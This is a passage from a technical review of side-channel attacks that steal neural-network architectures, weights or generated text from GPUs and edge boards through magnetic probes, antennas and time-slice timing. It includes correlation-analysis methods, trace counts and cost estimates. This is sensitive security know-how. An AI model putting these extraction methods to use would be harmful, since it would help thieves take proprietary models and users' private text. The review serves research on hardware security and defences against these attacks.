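The only language models for which Xiao and colleagues measured reconstruction were BERT variants, where the average edit distance was 0.093. BERT processes a whole passage in one run of the network. Models that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually run the whole network again for each piece of text they produce.

The researchers argue that ModelSpy extends naturally to large language models, and they show radio traces labelled "ChatGPT" and "Llama". The traces contain visible repeating patterns, which suggests that some structure leaks. But the researchers report no accuracy or edit distance for either model, so they haven't shown that ModelSpy can recover their architectures.

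The "ChatGPT" label is also doubtful, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers and outsiders can't download it. The trace may come from a related model that OpenAI has released, such as GPT-2, but the paper doesn't give the model's version or size for either trace. If the researchers used one of their five graphics cards, the model must have been fairly small. The card with the most memory has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most eight billion weights at two bytes each.

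Larger language models often run on several GPUs, with different layers on different cards, so an antenna would pick up a mixture of signals from different parts of the network. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals but leave this to future work.

There is some evidence that the signals from two GPUs can be separated. Zhan and colleagues recorded two AMD cards of the same model less than a metre apart and could tell their signals apart because the memory clocks ran at very slightly different frequencies. One computer was showing a blinking cursor and the other was playing a video, so the researchers only had to detect when each clock switched on and off. Reading layers requires following small changes in each signal's strength, and nobody in this line of work has yet reported doing that for two GPUs at once.

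## 2021 to 2025: recovering weights from a small GPU

The spy programs, the cable sensor and the antenna recovered architectures but no weights. To recover weights, researchers chose a smaller GPU and moved the sensor much closer. NVIDIA's Jetson Nano is a small computer for devices such as robots and drones. Its GPU has a single streaming multiprocessor with 128 arithmetic cores, and the board's owner can hold a magnetic probe right next to the chip. The first work on this board, in 2021, targeted architectures. By 2025, researchers had used the board to recover several thousand of an image classifier's roughly five million weights.

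### Layers, neurons and activation functions

Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, ran a small image classifier in PyTorch and inspected the traces by eye. Each convolution produced a burst of activity, followed by a smaller burst for pooling, and each fully connected layer produced a single peak. When they increased the number of fully connected layers from four to six, the extra peaks were easy to see, even though the operating system repeatedly interrupted the program and shifted the peaks in time.

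The number of neurons in a layer was harder to determine. A fully connected layer with 400 inputs and 120 neurons needs 48,000 multiplications, which takes 128 cores at least 375 rounds. One more neuron adds about three rounds, or a few billionths of a second at the GPU's full speed. Chmielewski and Weissbart tested layers of 30 to 100 neurons, averaging fifty measurements for each size. The running time grew steadily with the number of neurons, but noise hid the effect of a single neuron, so the attack gives an approximate count.

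The activation functions took different amounts of time to run. The table shows timings from fifty runs of each function on the 4,704 numbers that the first convolution produced.

| Activation function | Average time (µs) | Range (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.5 | 33–34 |
| Tanh | 36.0 | 34–37 |
| Sigmoid | 43.3 | 41–46 |
| Softmax | 124.5 | 123–127 |

The attacker must first know the size of the input, because a larger input makes every function slower. ReLU and tanh have such similar running times that one run might not distinguish them. These timings still give finer detail than Maia and colleagues' cable sensor could, which would take only one or two readings during a ReLU of this length.

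Chmielewski and Weissbart left recovering the weights to future work. They expected correlation analysis to work but saw two obstacles besides the noise. They didn't know how NVIDIA's software carried out the multiplications, and the GPU might compute many of the intermediate values at the same time.

### Telling 15 known networks apart

In 2024, Horváth and colleagues used the same board to identify which of 15 published image classifiers was running. The networks had between 2.5 million and 43.3 million weights. Related designs produced similar patterns but took different lengths of time. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4 but could be distinguished because its signal often dropped almost to zero.

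The researchers made eight copies of each network with different random weights. They trained a classifier on traces from five copies and tested it on traces from the other three. Using a single trace each time, it classified the architecture correctly for 99% of 900 test traces. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

The profiling and the attack ran on the same board, with its GPU slowed to about a twelfth of full speed, so the test was easier than a real theft would be. The attack also fails on any network outside the list unless the attacker extends the profiling.

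The classifier recognised the test copies of the networks even though it had never seen their random weights, and the researchers concluded that different weights barely affect the overall trace. This makes an architecture easy to recognise, but an attacker who wants the weights has to find a very small effect.

### Why the value of a weight affects the signal

Weights change the bits the chip stores, but as Rakin and colleagues pointed out, they don't change what a program does or which addresses it uses. A GPU keeps its intermediate results in registers, small stores next to the arithmetic circuits. When a register's contents change, the flipping bits draw a little current, which produces a magnetic field.

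Researchers use two simple models of this effect. The Hamming weight of a number is how many 1s it has in binary, so 3 (0011) has a weight of 2 and 15 (1111) has a weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many of their bits differ, so replacing 3 with 15 in a register flips two bits. In both models, the signal rises in proportion to the count.

The cable sensor missed this effect because it was too slow. It took a reading every 20 microseconds, and at the Jetson Nano's top speed of 921 million cycles a second, that interval covers about 18,000 cycles, so small differences between individual numbers largely average out. A fast probe beside the chip can follow the cycles in which the GPU handles a particular multiplication.

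A weight on its own would still be hard to read, because it stays the same every time the network runs. But the network multiplies it by an input that changes, so the result changes in a pattern that depends on the weight.

### Testing guesses against the traces

The attacker uses correlation analysis to search for that pattern. They record the network while it processes many known inputs, then calculate the product of each input and one candidate weight. The number of 1s in each product gives a predicted signal. The attacker does the same for every other candidate and keeps the one whose predictions best match the recordings.

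The usual measure of the match is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the prediction for input $i$, $t_i$ is the reading in that input's trace at the moment of the multiplication, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{t}$ are their averages. $\rho$ is 1 if the readings rise in exact proportion to the predictions, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker doesn't need to know the signal's absolute strength, since multiplying all the readings by ten leaves $\rho$ unchanged.

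Suppose the secret weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker has recorded four inputs:

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 19 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 16 |

The readings average 16, and the predictions for a weight of 3 average 2.75. Putting the differences from these averages into the formula gives $6 / (\sqrt{2.75} \times \sqrt{14})$, or 0.97. The predictions for a weight of 5 give $1 / (\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{14})$, or 0.19, so the attacker concludes that the weight is 3.

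These four inputs could not rule out a weight of 6. Doubling a whole number only adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, so 6 gives exactly the same predictions as 3. A neural network adds each product to a running total, which breaks most of these ties because the extra 0 changes how the digits add up.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues had already recovered a network's weights from a simple edge device by feeding it known random inputs (*SCA Strikes Back*). Other researchers had done the same on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. The fastest of these targets ran at 320 million cycles a second, and none had a GPU's many parallel threads.

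### What parallel threads cost the attacker

In the toy example, the reading depends almost entirely on one product. On a GPU, other threads flip bits at the same moment, so the correlation with any one product is much smaller. In a 2024 talk, *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues showed plots of successful recoveries with correlation scales that go up to only about 0.01 or 0.02.

An attacker can still use a correlation this small by collecting enough traces. With $N$ traces, a wrong guess unrelated to the signal will have a correlation of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ by chance, which is 0.01 for 10,000 traces. The highest correlation among 35,000 such guesses would be about four times that. A true correlation of 0.01 would therefore be indistinguishable from those of wrong guesses at 10,000 traces, and would only equal the highest of them at about 160,000.

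Standaert (2016), in *Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis*, gives the general rule. The number of traces needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{c}{\rho^2}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that depends on the number of candidates and on how certain the attacker wants to be. Halving the correlation makes the attack four times as long.

The same lecture shows how parallel work reduces the correlation. If $n$ equal and independent sources contribute to a signal and the attacker can predict $m$ of them, the correlation between the prediction and the whole signal is $\sqrt{m/n}$. If an attack on an eight-bit circuit takes 10 traces, an attacker who can predict only eight bits of a circuit that processes 32 at once has half the correlation and needs 40 traces. On a 128-bit circuit, the attacker needs 160.

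On a GPU, the number of traces needed likewise grows in proportion to the number of active threads, as long as the threads are independent. If several threads multiply the same weight by different inputs, an attacker who knows those inputs can predict all the products together, which turns some of the noise into signal. Horváth and colleagues mention this option, but it requires the attacker to know more about how the GPU loads its inputs.

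### Finding the right moment in the trace

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues reported what they believe is the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. Their attack targets networks that run on TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast inference. NVIDIA doesn't publish TensorRT's source code, but the researchers could disassemble the compiled program to see the order of the multiplications, which removed one of the obstacles from 2021.

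Each convolution runs in three stages. The program sets up its registers, does the multiplications, and then adds the bias (a learned number that a filter adds to each of its results) and applies ReLU. The threads wait for each other between stages, so the signal drops almost to zero and the stages are easy to see.

To find individual multiplications within the second stage, the researchers used a board on which they could set the weights. They recorded some runs with one weight fixed and others with that weight random, keeping the inputs the same and all other weights at zero. They then compared the average signals of the two groups at every point in the trace. The signal depended on that weight wherever the averages differed by more than chance would explain.

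For correlation analysis, the attacker needs the points where the GPU stores a result that combines a weight with an input. Loading a weight from memory also produces a signal that depends on the weight, but this signal doesn't change with the input, so there is nothing to correlate.

The traces also have to line up, because averaging over different moments would blur the signal. In the researchers' first test network, the second layer's pattern varied from run to run when both layers used the same version of NVIDIA's convolution program. For that layer, the researchers kept only the roughly 40% of traces that matched well enough to use.

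### One weight at a time

A filter with five weights and a bias computes

$$\text{ReLU}(w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + w_3 m_3 + w_4 m_4 + w_5 m_5 + b)$$

where the $m$ values are inputs, the $w$ values are weights and $b$ is the bias. An attacker who tried to guess everything from the final result would have far too many combinations to test. But the GPU computes the sum in steps and stores each partial sum in a register:

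$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} w_i m_i$$

The first partial sum depends only on $w_1$. Once the attacker finds $w_1$, the only unknown in the second partial sum is $w_2$, and so on. Horváth and colleagues assumed that every weight lies between −5 and 5, which leaves 35,330 possible values in the 16-bit format the network used. Recovering five weights one by one takes about 177,000 guesses, while testing every combination would take more than $10^{22}$.

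After recovering the last weight, the attacker recovers the bias the same way, from the result the GPU stores after adding it. The attacker then knows the whole first layer, so they can calculate its outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, and repeat the process for that layer.

The attacker needs to know the architecture to follow this order and must see the inputs, but doesn't have to choose them. In the first test, the network received 500 numbers at a time, but the attack used only the first five to recover the first layer and the first nine to recover the second.

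### From 12 numbers to 9,564

The target in that first test was a tiny network with two convolutional layers. Each layer had a single filter with five weights and a bias, for a total of 12 unknown numbers. Horváth and colleagues collected 15 million traces over ten days while the Jetson Nano ran at full speed.

The correct candidate usually rose towards the top of the ranking quickly but took much longer to reach first place. For one weight with a true value of −1.22, the leading candidate after 3.2 million traces was −1.212, less than 1% away, and the correct value ranked 106th. The correct value needed more than five million traces to reach first place. Another weight in the first layer needed more than eight million, while two weights in the second layer needed 0.8 million and 1.2 million. The biases needed more than ten million.

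One would expect lower numbers from the $c/\rho^2$ rule alone. It concerns how well the right answer stands out from unrelated guesses, whereas close values such as −1.212 and −1.22 lead to very similar predictions. The researchers suspect that the signal mainly reveals a number's exponent, which sets its rough size, and less about the digits that set its exact value.

They later extended the attack to EfficientNetB0, a published image classifier, and to a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. The weights on the newer board were eight-bit integers, which save memory and time. The shares in the last row are based on a total of 5.3 million parameters, the count Horváth and colleagues list for EfficientNetB0 in their study of 15 architectures.

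| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Biases recovered | Yes | No |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Share of the whole network | about 0.18% | about 0.006% |

At the speed of the first test, collecting 20 million traces would take about 13 days. Horváth and colleagues expect that attacking more layers of the 16-bit network would require more computation but not more traces, because one recording can cover every layer.

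### When one sum hides four weights

Eight-bit weights are easier to guess one at a time because each has only 256 possible values. In the first layer, an average of 300,000 traces was enough to rank the correct weight first. The second layer is harder because, to save time, the GPU multiplies four eight-bit weights by four inputs in a single instruction and stores only the total. The attacker then has to guess all four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. The first layer of the test network did not have this problem because it had only one input channel, like a black-and-white picture, so only one weight at a time contributed to the total.

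The biases of the eight-bit network were 32-bit numbers, which also have about 4.3 billion possible values. Horváth and colleagues did not have the computing power to search that many.

An attacker can get around the grouping by using traces in which three of the four inputs are zero, because a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the total. ReLU produces many zeros, so some traces will meet this condition by chance. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would be usable, and the attacker would need 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 usable ones. Choosing inputs that lead to zeros in the right places would be quicker, but the researchers say it is unclear whether this works for deeper layers.

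They did show that chosen inputs work when the attacker controls the layer's input directly. On a network with one fully connected layer of 512 neurons, they set three inputs in every group of four to zero and recovered individual weights with about 300,000 traces. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the same traces can be used for each one, and a wider layer doesn't require more.

The eight-bit tests also check the argument about parallel threads. Processing 16 inputs together instead of one raised the number of threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232, yet 500,000 traces were still enough. This is probably because a small GPU can't run all those threads at the same time. Most of them wait, which makes the trace longer but adds little noise to any one point in it. For the attacker, the number of threads active at once matters more than the total, and it is much higher on a large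 GPU.

### How errors spread

A mistake in one weight affects every later partial sum in the same filter. In a filter with nine weights, a wrong third weight distorts the predictions for the six weights after it and for the bias. It also distorts the filter's output, which the attacker needs as an input to attack the next layer.

The attacker also has no direct way to confirm an answer. Horváth and colleagues already knew the correct weight, so they could see when it rose to first place. An attacker would see only that −1.212 ranked first after 3.2 million traces, and might stop there. It would help to collect more traces and check whether the top candidate changes. A sudden drop in the correlations for later weights could also indicate an earlier mistake.

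As with architectures, even a low error rate makes a perfect copy unlikely. But a neural network tolerates small errors, whereas one wrong bit in a cipher's key can make the result useless. A weight of −1.212 instead of −1.22 would probably make no noticeable difference to a classifier's answers. The error could do more harm to the attack, because a small change in a sum can alter many of its binary digits and so spoil the predictions for the next weight.

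How much this matters in a deep network is unknown, because nobody rebuilt one. The only complete network recovered was the one with 12 parameters. The attack on EfficientNetB0 stopped after two layers, so there is no complete copy whose accuracy could be compared with the original's. The researchers narrowed the claim in their abstract accordingly. In 2023, they wrote that the attack could "completely extract" a network's parameters, but the version that Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) presented at USENIX Security claims only that *BarraCUDA* can recover parameters of real-world networks.

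The recovered layers may also be the least valuable. The early layers of image classifiers tend to detect simple features such as edges, which are similar across many networks. The later layers hold most of the weights and most of what is specific to the owner's data.

### What a complete theft would take

In their 2024 talk, Horváth and colleagues said that finding one 16-bit weight took five minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. Five million weights would take about 417,000 hours, or nearly 48 years, on one card. The filters in a layer are independent, so many cards could share the work, and the researchers estimated the total cost at $50,000 to $60,000. That implies a low price of about 13 cents per hour for each card. In the paper, they describe a full extraction as beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

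According to the same talk, training the 48 networks behind Tesla's Autopilot takes 70,000 GPU hours. The comparison is rough because the hardware probably differs, but stealing five million weights this way could take several times as much computing as training a commercial driving system. A thief who has suitable training data would do better to train a new network. The attack makes more sense when the data is private or impossible to collect again, as with medical records, or when the thief needs an exact copy.

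The attacker also needs the device for days or weeks, a way to record the inputs it processes, and a second board of the same type for profiling. The researchers had an electronic signal that marked the start of each run, but a thief might have to find the start from the recording alone. Someone with this much access may be able to copy the network from the device's storage instead. Chmielewski and Weissbart acknowledge this and argue that side channels become worthwhile when the manufacturer has blocked the easier routes, for instance by preventing users from reading the software.

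Horváth and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in September 2023. Two months later, NVIDIA classified it as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to their systems. A company that keeps its computers in a locked room can follow that advice, but a manufacturer that sells drones or cars with the network inside can't, because the buyer may be the attacker.

*Kraken* (2026) points out that the multiplications *BarraCUDA* attacked ran on the GPU's general-purpose cores, while large language models rely heavily on Tensor Cores, which do more work in parallel and so add more noise.

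## 2026: Tensor Cores and large language models

In March 2026, most of the *BarraCUDA* team released *Kraken*, which they describe as the first recovery of weights from Tensor Cores. With a probe beside a small GPU, they recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a test network. With an antenna a metre from a larger GPU running a language model, they could tell that the signal depended on the model's weights. However, they correctly identified only one of those weights, and only by assuming they already knew seven others.

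### How a Tensor Core multiplies matrices

A general-purpose GPU core multiplies a few numbers at a time and adds the result to a running total, while a Tensor Core instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. All 32 threads of a warp carry out the instruction together. According to Apache TVM's *gemm*, a documentation page for an open-source neural-network compiler, the inputs, weights and running totals are in registers during the instruction.

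Suppose the inputs form two rows, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights form one column, 5 and 6:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot 5+2\cdot 6\\ 3\cdot 5+4\cdot 6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight 5 affects both results, which gives an attacker two chances to observe it. But each result also depends on the weight 6, so the attacker can't test guesses about either weight on its own.

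In the near-field test, each instruction multiplied a 16×16 matrix of inputs by a 16×8 matrix of weights, all eight-bit integers. Each row of inputs came from a different part of the picture, and each column of weights from a different filter. The result was a 16×8 matrix of running totals, so the warp updated 128 of them at nearly the same moment.

### Why predicting one value isn't enough

*BarraCUDA* predicted how many bits would flip when the GPU updated a single running total. On a Tensor Core, 127 other totals change at the same time. If all 128 totals contribute equally and independently to the signal, the correlation between one total and the whole signal is at most $\sqrt{1/128}$, or about 0.09. Noise from the rest of the chip lowers the correlation further.

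However, 16 of the 128 totals depend on any given weight, because the instruction multiplies that weight by one input from each row. *Kraken* therefore adds up the predicted bit flips in all 16:

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{16}\text{HD}(s_i,\,s_i')$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the contents of a register before and after the instruction, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. The researchers call this a warp-level model. It treats the other 112 totals as noise.

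In the idealised case, the correlation rises fourfold to $\sqrt{16/128}$, or about 0.35, so the attacker needs only a sixteenth as many traces.

The small matrix above shows why the extra registers help. Suppose the attacker sets the second input in each row to zero, so that only the first weight matters, and both registers start at zero. A weight of 5 then produces 5 (101) and 15 (1111), which flips two bits in the first register and four in the second. A weight of 6 produces 6 (110) and 18 (10010), which flips two bits in each. An attacker who predicts only the first register can't distinguish the two weights, but the predicted totals across both registers are six flips for a weight of 5 and four for a weight of 6.

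### What "higher-order" means

The paper's full title refers to "higher-order" attacks, a term from cryptography. Some ciphers use masking, which splits a secret into random parts and processes them at different moments. No single reading then depends on the secret, so an attacker has to combine readings from several moments in the same trace.

The network in *Kraken* has no masking, but combining leakage from several moments is still useful because the GPU uses each weight many times in one run. In a convolution, for example, the GPU multiplies each weight by a new input at every position of the filter.

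For two such moments, $x$ and $y$, the attacker adds the warp-level predictions and combines the readings:

$$P_{\text{comb}}=P_x+P_y \qquad t_{\text{comb}}=(t_x+t_y)^2$$

The attacker then looks for the guess whose combined predictions correlate best with the combined readings. The researchers squared the sum of the readings because this worked best in their tests. If the moments leak equally and their noise is independent, combining three should cut the number of traces needed to about a third.

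### Recovering 288 weights

The near-field target was the Jetson Orin Nano, the newer of the two boards in *BarraCUDA*. It ran an image network with two convolutional layers, and the researchers recovered every weight in the first layer.

| | *BarraCUDA*, eight-bit weights | *Kraken*, one moment | *Kraken*, three moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | General-purpose cores | Tensor Cores | Tensor Cores |
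| Traces needed | 300,000 on average | 100,000 on average | 10,000 for one example weight |

The paper compares its average of 100,000 traces with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* needed, which exaggerates the gain. Horváth and colleagues needed millions mainly for 16-bit weights on the older board. Compared with their eight-bit average, the gain is about threefold. The new attack targeted a faster chip and a more parallel circuit, so the new model may have improved the prediction by more than threefold.

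Even the threefold figure is somewhat uncertain, because the sentence before the 100,000 figure gives the new method's average as 300,000 traces. That number matches the earlier attack's average and may be a mistake. If it is correct, the new method needed as many traces on average as the earlier attack.

The result for three moments is promising, but it is for a single weight, not an average. The probe's position also limits how many moments an attacker can combine, because the probe picks up only some of the running totals from any one position. The network's first layer ran on four multiprocessors, and all four leaked weights, though each may not have revealed every weight.

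The attacker also had to choose the inputs. A Tensor Core result of this kind can combine 16 eight-bit weights, so an attacker would have $2^{128}$ combinations to test. But in this layer, the software loaded only four weights from each filter at a time, so the researchers could set three of the four inputs to zero, as in *BarraCUDA*, and recover one weight at a time.

As before, this is harder in deeper layers, whose inputs the attacker can't set directly. The researchers suggest setting only two inputs to zero and guessing two weights together, which leaves 65,536 combinations. They expect guessing all four together to take more traces.

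### Listening to a language model

The researchers also tested whether weights leak beyond the near field. Getting a probe close to a large graphics card may require removing its heatsink, which can make the card overheat and shut down. Their second target was a GeForce RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the GPU in some tests and 100 centimetres away, behind glass, in others.

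The antenna monitored the GPU's core clock. The memory clock gave a stronger signal, but the researchers expected the core clock to reveal more about the numbers in the calculation, because it is closer to the circuits that process them.

The model's passes through the network were easy to see as separate blocks in the trace. Each pass produces one token (a word or piece of a word), so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches took visibly longer, although the time did not grow in proportion to batch size.

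The leaked token count and batch size, which the paper calls hyperparameters, are settings for one run and don't reveal the number or size of the model's layers. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already identified the architecture. Xiao and colleagues had also shown traces of language models without measuring how much of the architecture the traces revealed.

The researchers next tested whether the traces depended on the numbers being processed. They compared traces made with fixed inputs against traces made with random ones, and after 50,000 traces found clear differences throughout the recording. They then kept the inputs fixed and changed a single weight in the first layer, a change they could detect after 300,000 traces.

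The clearer effect of the inputs is unsurprising, since the researchers changed all the inputs at once but only one weight. The setup of the weight test also made the effect somewhat easier to detect. Every batch contained 32 or 128 copies of the same input, so the GPU repeated the same calculation many times in each run. A service that batches different requests would produce a more mixed signal.

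### One weight, with seven already known

A detectable difference shows that a weight affects the signal, but not that an attacker can work out its value. To test whether an attacker could, the researchers used correlation analysis on one weight from each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices. A language model uses these matrices to decide how strongly each token should influence the others.

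The researchers recorded two million traces from a metre away, through glass. They repeated each of 4,000 inputs 500 times and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise. Each weight had 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for the query weight, fifth for the key weight and twelfth for the value weight. A random ranking would place it around 2,550th on average.

One million traces captured at 25 centimetres without glass gave better results than two million captured at one metre through glass. Because both the distance and the glass changed, this comparison doesn't show how much the glass mattered.

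These results are evidence of leakage, but each Tensor Core result on this card combined eight 16-bit weights, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew all but the one being recovered. They recovered no complete matrix or layer, and they say that exploiting the far-field leakage isn't yet practical.

An attacker who doesn't know the other weights could try to keep their combined contribution constant:

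$$s = w_8x_8 + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{7}w_ix_i}_{\text{kept constant}}$$

The constant part is a 32-bit number, so the attacker could guess it together with $w_8$, which leaves about 22 trillion combinations ($2^{32}\times 5{,}106$). But the attacker would have to change $x_8$ while keeping the other seven inputs fixed. This normally isn't possible in a language model, because each token is converted into a fixed list of numbers and choosing a different token changes the whole list. The researchers mention using a laser to force values inside the chip, but say this may not be very practical. The attacker could instead target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Core, but the researchers don't know exactly how it orders them.

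The researchers hope to reduce the work by attacking models customised with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a public model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. For a 2,048×2,048 matrix, a typical LoRA add-on might consist of two thin matrices, 2,048×8 and 8×2,048. Together they have 32,768 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix.

Even that would take a lot of computation, because each weight has 22 trillion possible combinations. Horváth and colleagues could test about 35,000 candidates in six minutes on one graphics card, using as many as 20 million traces. If the time grows in proportion to both the candidates and the traces, one card would need about 1.4 years to test every combination for one weight on 4,000 averaged traces, and about 46,000 years for the whole small add-on. *Kraken* describes the search as feasible for an attacker with enough computing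 power, but that would require an enormous number of cards or much faster software.

### Recovering words instead of weights

Physical signals from a language model can reveal its text without revealing its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a magnetic probe against the board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, and recorded its signals while it ran Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. They targeted the last step before the model produces each token.

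At that step, 2,048 numbers summarise the text so far. The model multiplies them by a matrix with one row for each of its 128,256 possible tokens, which gives each token a score. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the 2,048 numbers from the recording, then calculated the scores using the matrix, which is public.

For 50 medical and privacy-related words that had appeared in training, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For new words, its median rank was 54, and it was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. The main test used the same prompt wording as the training recordings, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder to recover.

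This attack threatens the user's privacy rather than the owner's model. It works because the attacker already has the weights. It did not involve a GPU or far-field signals.

### The same rate for seven billion weights

The near-field result gives a rough idea of what stealing a larger model would require. Suppose the model has seven billion eight-bit weights, each weight needs 100,000 traces, and the attacker can record three million traces a day. Horváth and colleagues recorded at roughly that rate on the Jetson Orin Nano, if their one day of recording produced three million traces, the most they needed.

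The answer depends mostly on how many weights the attacker can recover from the same traces:

| Weights recovered from each set of traces | Total traces | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 700 trillion | about 640,000 years |
| A quarter of the model | 400,000 | about 3 hours |
| The whole model | 100,000 | less than an hour |

Sharing traces is reasonable in principle because an ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights in every pass. Horváth and colleagues had already shared traces between the neurons of a fully connected layer. The middle row assumes that the attacker can set three inputs in every group of four to zero and use a separate set of traces for each position.

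The recording times in the last two rows are too low for a real model, because a pass through seven billion weights takes much longer than one through a tiny test network. At a tenth of a second per pass, 400,000 traces would take about 11 hours. That is still manageable, but the attacker would also need to control the inputs to every layer, line up the traces throughout each pass, and pick up a usable signal from every multiprocessor. Attacking a model spread over several GPUs would require more sensors.

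The attacker must also analyse each weight separately, even if all the weights share the same traces. The analysis took Horváth and colleagues about five minutes per eight-bit weight. If analysing a third as many traces takes a third as long, seven billion weights would need about 22,000 years on one graphics card. At roughly 13 cents an hour, the price implied by the team's earlier estimate, that would cost about $25 million.

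That estimate assumes the attacker can limit each weight to 256 candidates by setting the other inputs to zero. Nobody has shown how to do that inside a language model.

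## 2026: the length of a time slice as the signal

The attacks on weights needed a probe or an antenna near the GPU. At USENIX Security in August 2026, Kim and colleagues presented an attack that needs only an ordinary program on the victim's GPU. The program repeatedly measures how long it waits while the victim uses the chip. The researchers could usually tell from these waits which of 20 published image networks the victim was training.

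*Leaky DNN* also spied on a victim program that took turns with it on the GPU, but it read performance counters, which NVIDIA's current drivers block ordinary users from reading by default. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* reads no counters and needs no elevated privileges. It worked with a driver from April 2025 on the newest of the three cards tested.

### One interruption per measurement

Suppose a time slice can last at most about two milliseconds and the spy starts a task that takes slightly longer. The GPU runs most of the task, switches to the victim for one time slice, and then returns to finish the rest. The spy knows how long the task takes on an idle GPU, so any extra time must come from the victim's slice and the overhead of the interruption.

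The length of a time slice can reveal how much work the victim had waiting, because not every slice lasts the full two milliseconds. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) describes the list that determines which program an NVIDIA GPU runs next. The GPU goes through the list in order and moves on when a program's time runs out, or earlier if the program has no more work waiting. A victim with only 0.5 milliseconds of work waiting therefore gives up the GPU after 0.5 milliseconds.

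Earlier spy programs filled a cache or kept other parts of the chip busy so that the victim would disturb them. The new spy runs an empty loop on a single thread, which does no useful arithmetic and reads no data from memory. It needs to compete with the victim only for time on the GPU.

Kim and colleagues timed the wait with NVIDIA software functions whose measurements include other programs' turns. Any user's program can call these functions, which have a resolution of half a microsecond.

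### Finding the two-millisecond limit

NVIDIA hasn't fully documented how long a slice can last, so Kim and colleagues measured it. On an RTX 3080, they ran the empty loop alone and then alongside a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices, taking about 1.8 milliseconds per multiplication. They lengthened the loop from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds in 0.5-millisecond steps and took 50 measurements at each length.

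Loops of up to two milliseconds took the same time whether or not the other program was running. Loops of 2.5 to 4 milliseconds took about two milliseconds longer when it was running, which is one 1.8-millisecond slice plus 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. The delay grew again at loop lengths of 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds, as expected if each of these lengths caused another interruption.

The researchers then repeated the test in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The first loop to show a delay was 2.1 milliseconds long, so the limit must be between about 2.0 and 2.1 milliseconds. A graphics program that drew a rotating square produced noisier measurements, but the delays began at the same loop lengths.

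The RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 4090 had the same limit. Together with the RTX 3080, they cover three generations of NVIDIA chips released between 2018 and 2022.

Other sources give similar figures. Bakita and Anderson's published example lists allow each program two milliseconds, although each limit can be set separately. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs*, a guide for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, shows a slice of 2.083 milliseconds, or 1/480 of a second. The guide covers a different scheduler, so the match may be a coincidence.

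GPUs from AMD and Intel also use time slicing, and Intel's drivers allow five milliseconds by default. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work on these GPUs if the loop is adjusted, but they tested only NVIDIA cards.

### From a wait to the victim's slice

The measurements fit a simple formula. If the loop takes $d$ milliseconds alone and the GPU interrupts it $n$ times, each time for a victim slice of $v$ milliseconds, the total time is about

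$$T = d + n\,(v + 0.2)$$

The table applies this to a victim whose slices last 0.5 milliseconds. The totals match those that Kim and colleagues measured.

| Loop alone (ms) | Interruptions | Calculation | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 + 1.5 + 0.6 | 8.6 |

With the shortest loop, the spy can subtract 2.7 from the total to get the length of one slice. With a longer loop, the total includes two or three slices, and the spy can't determine the length of each. The researchers tested all three loops on victims with different amounts of work and found that the 2.5-millisecond loop separated the victims most clearly.

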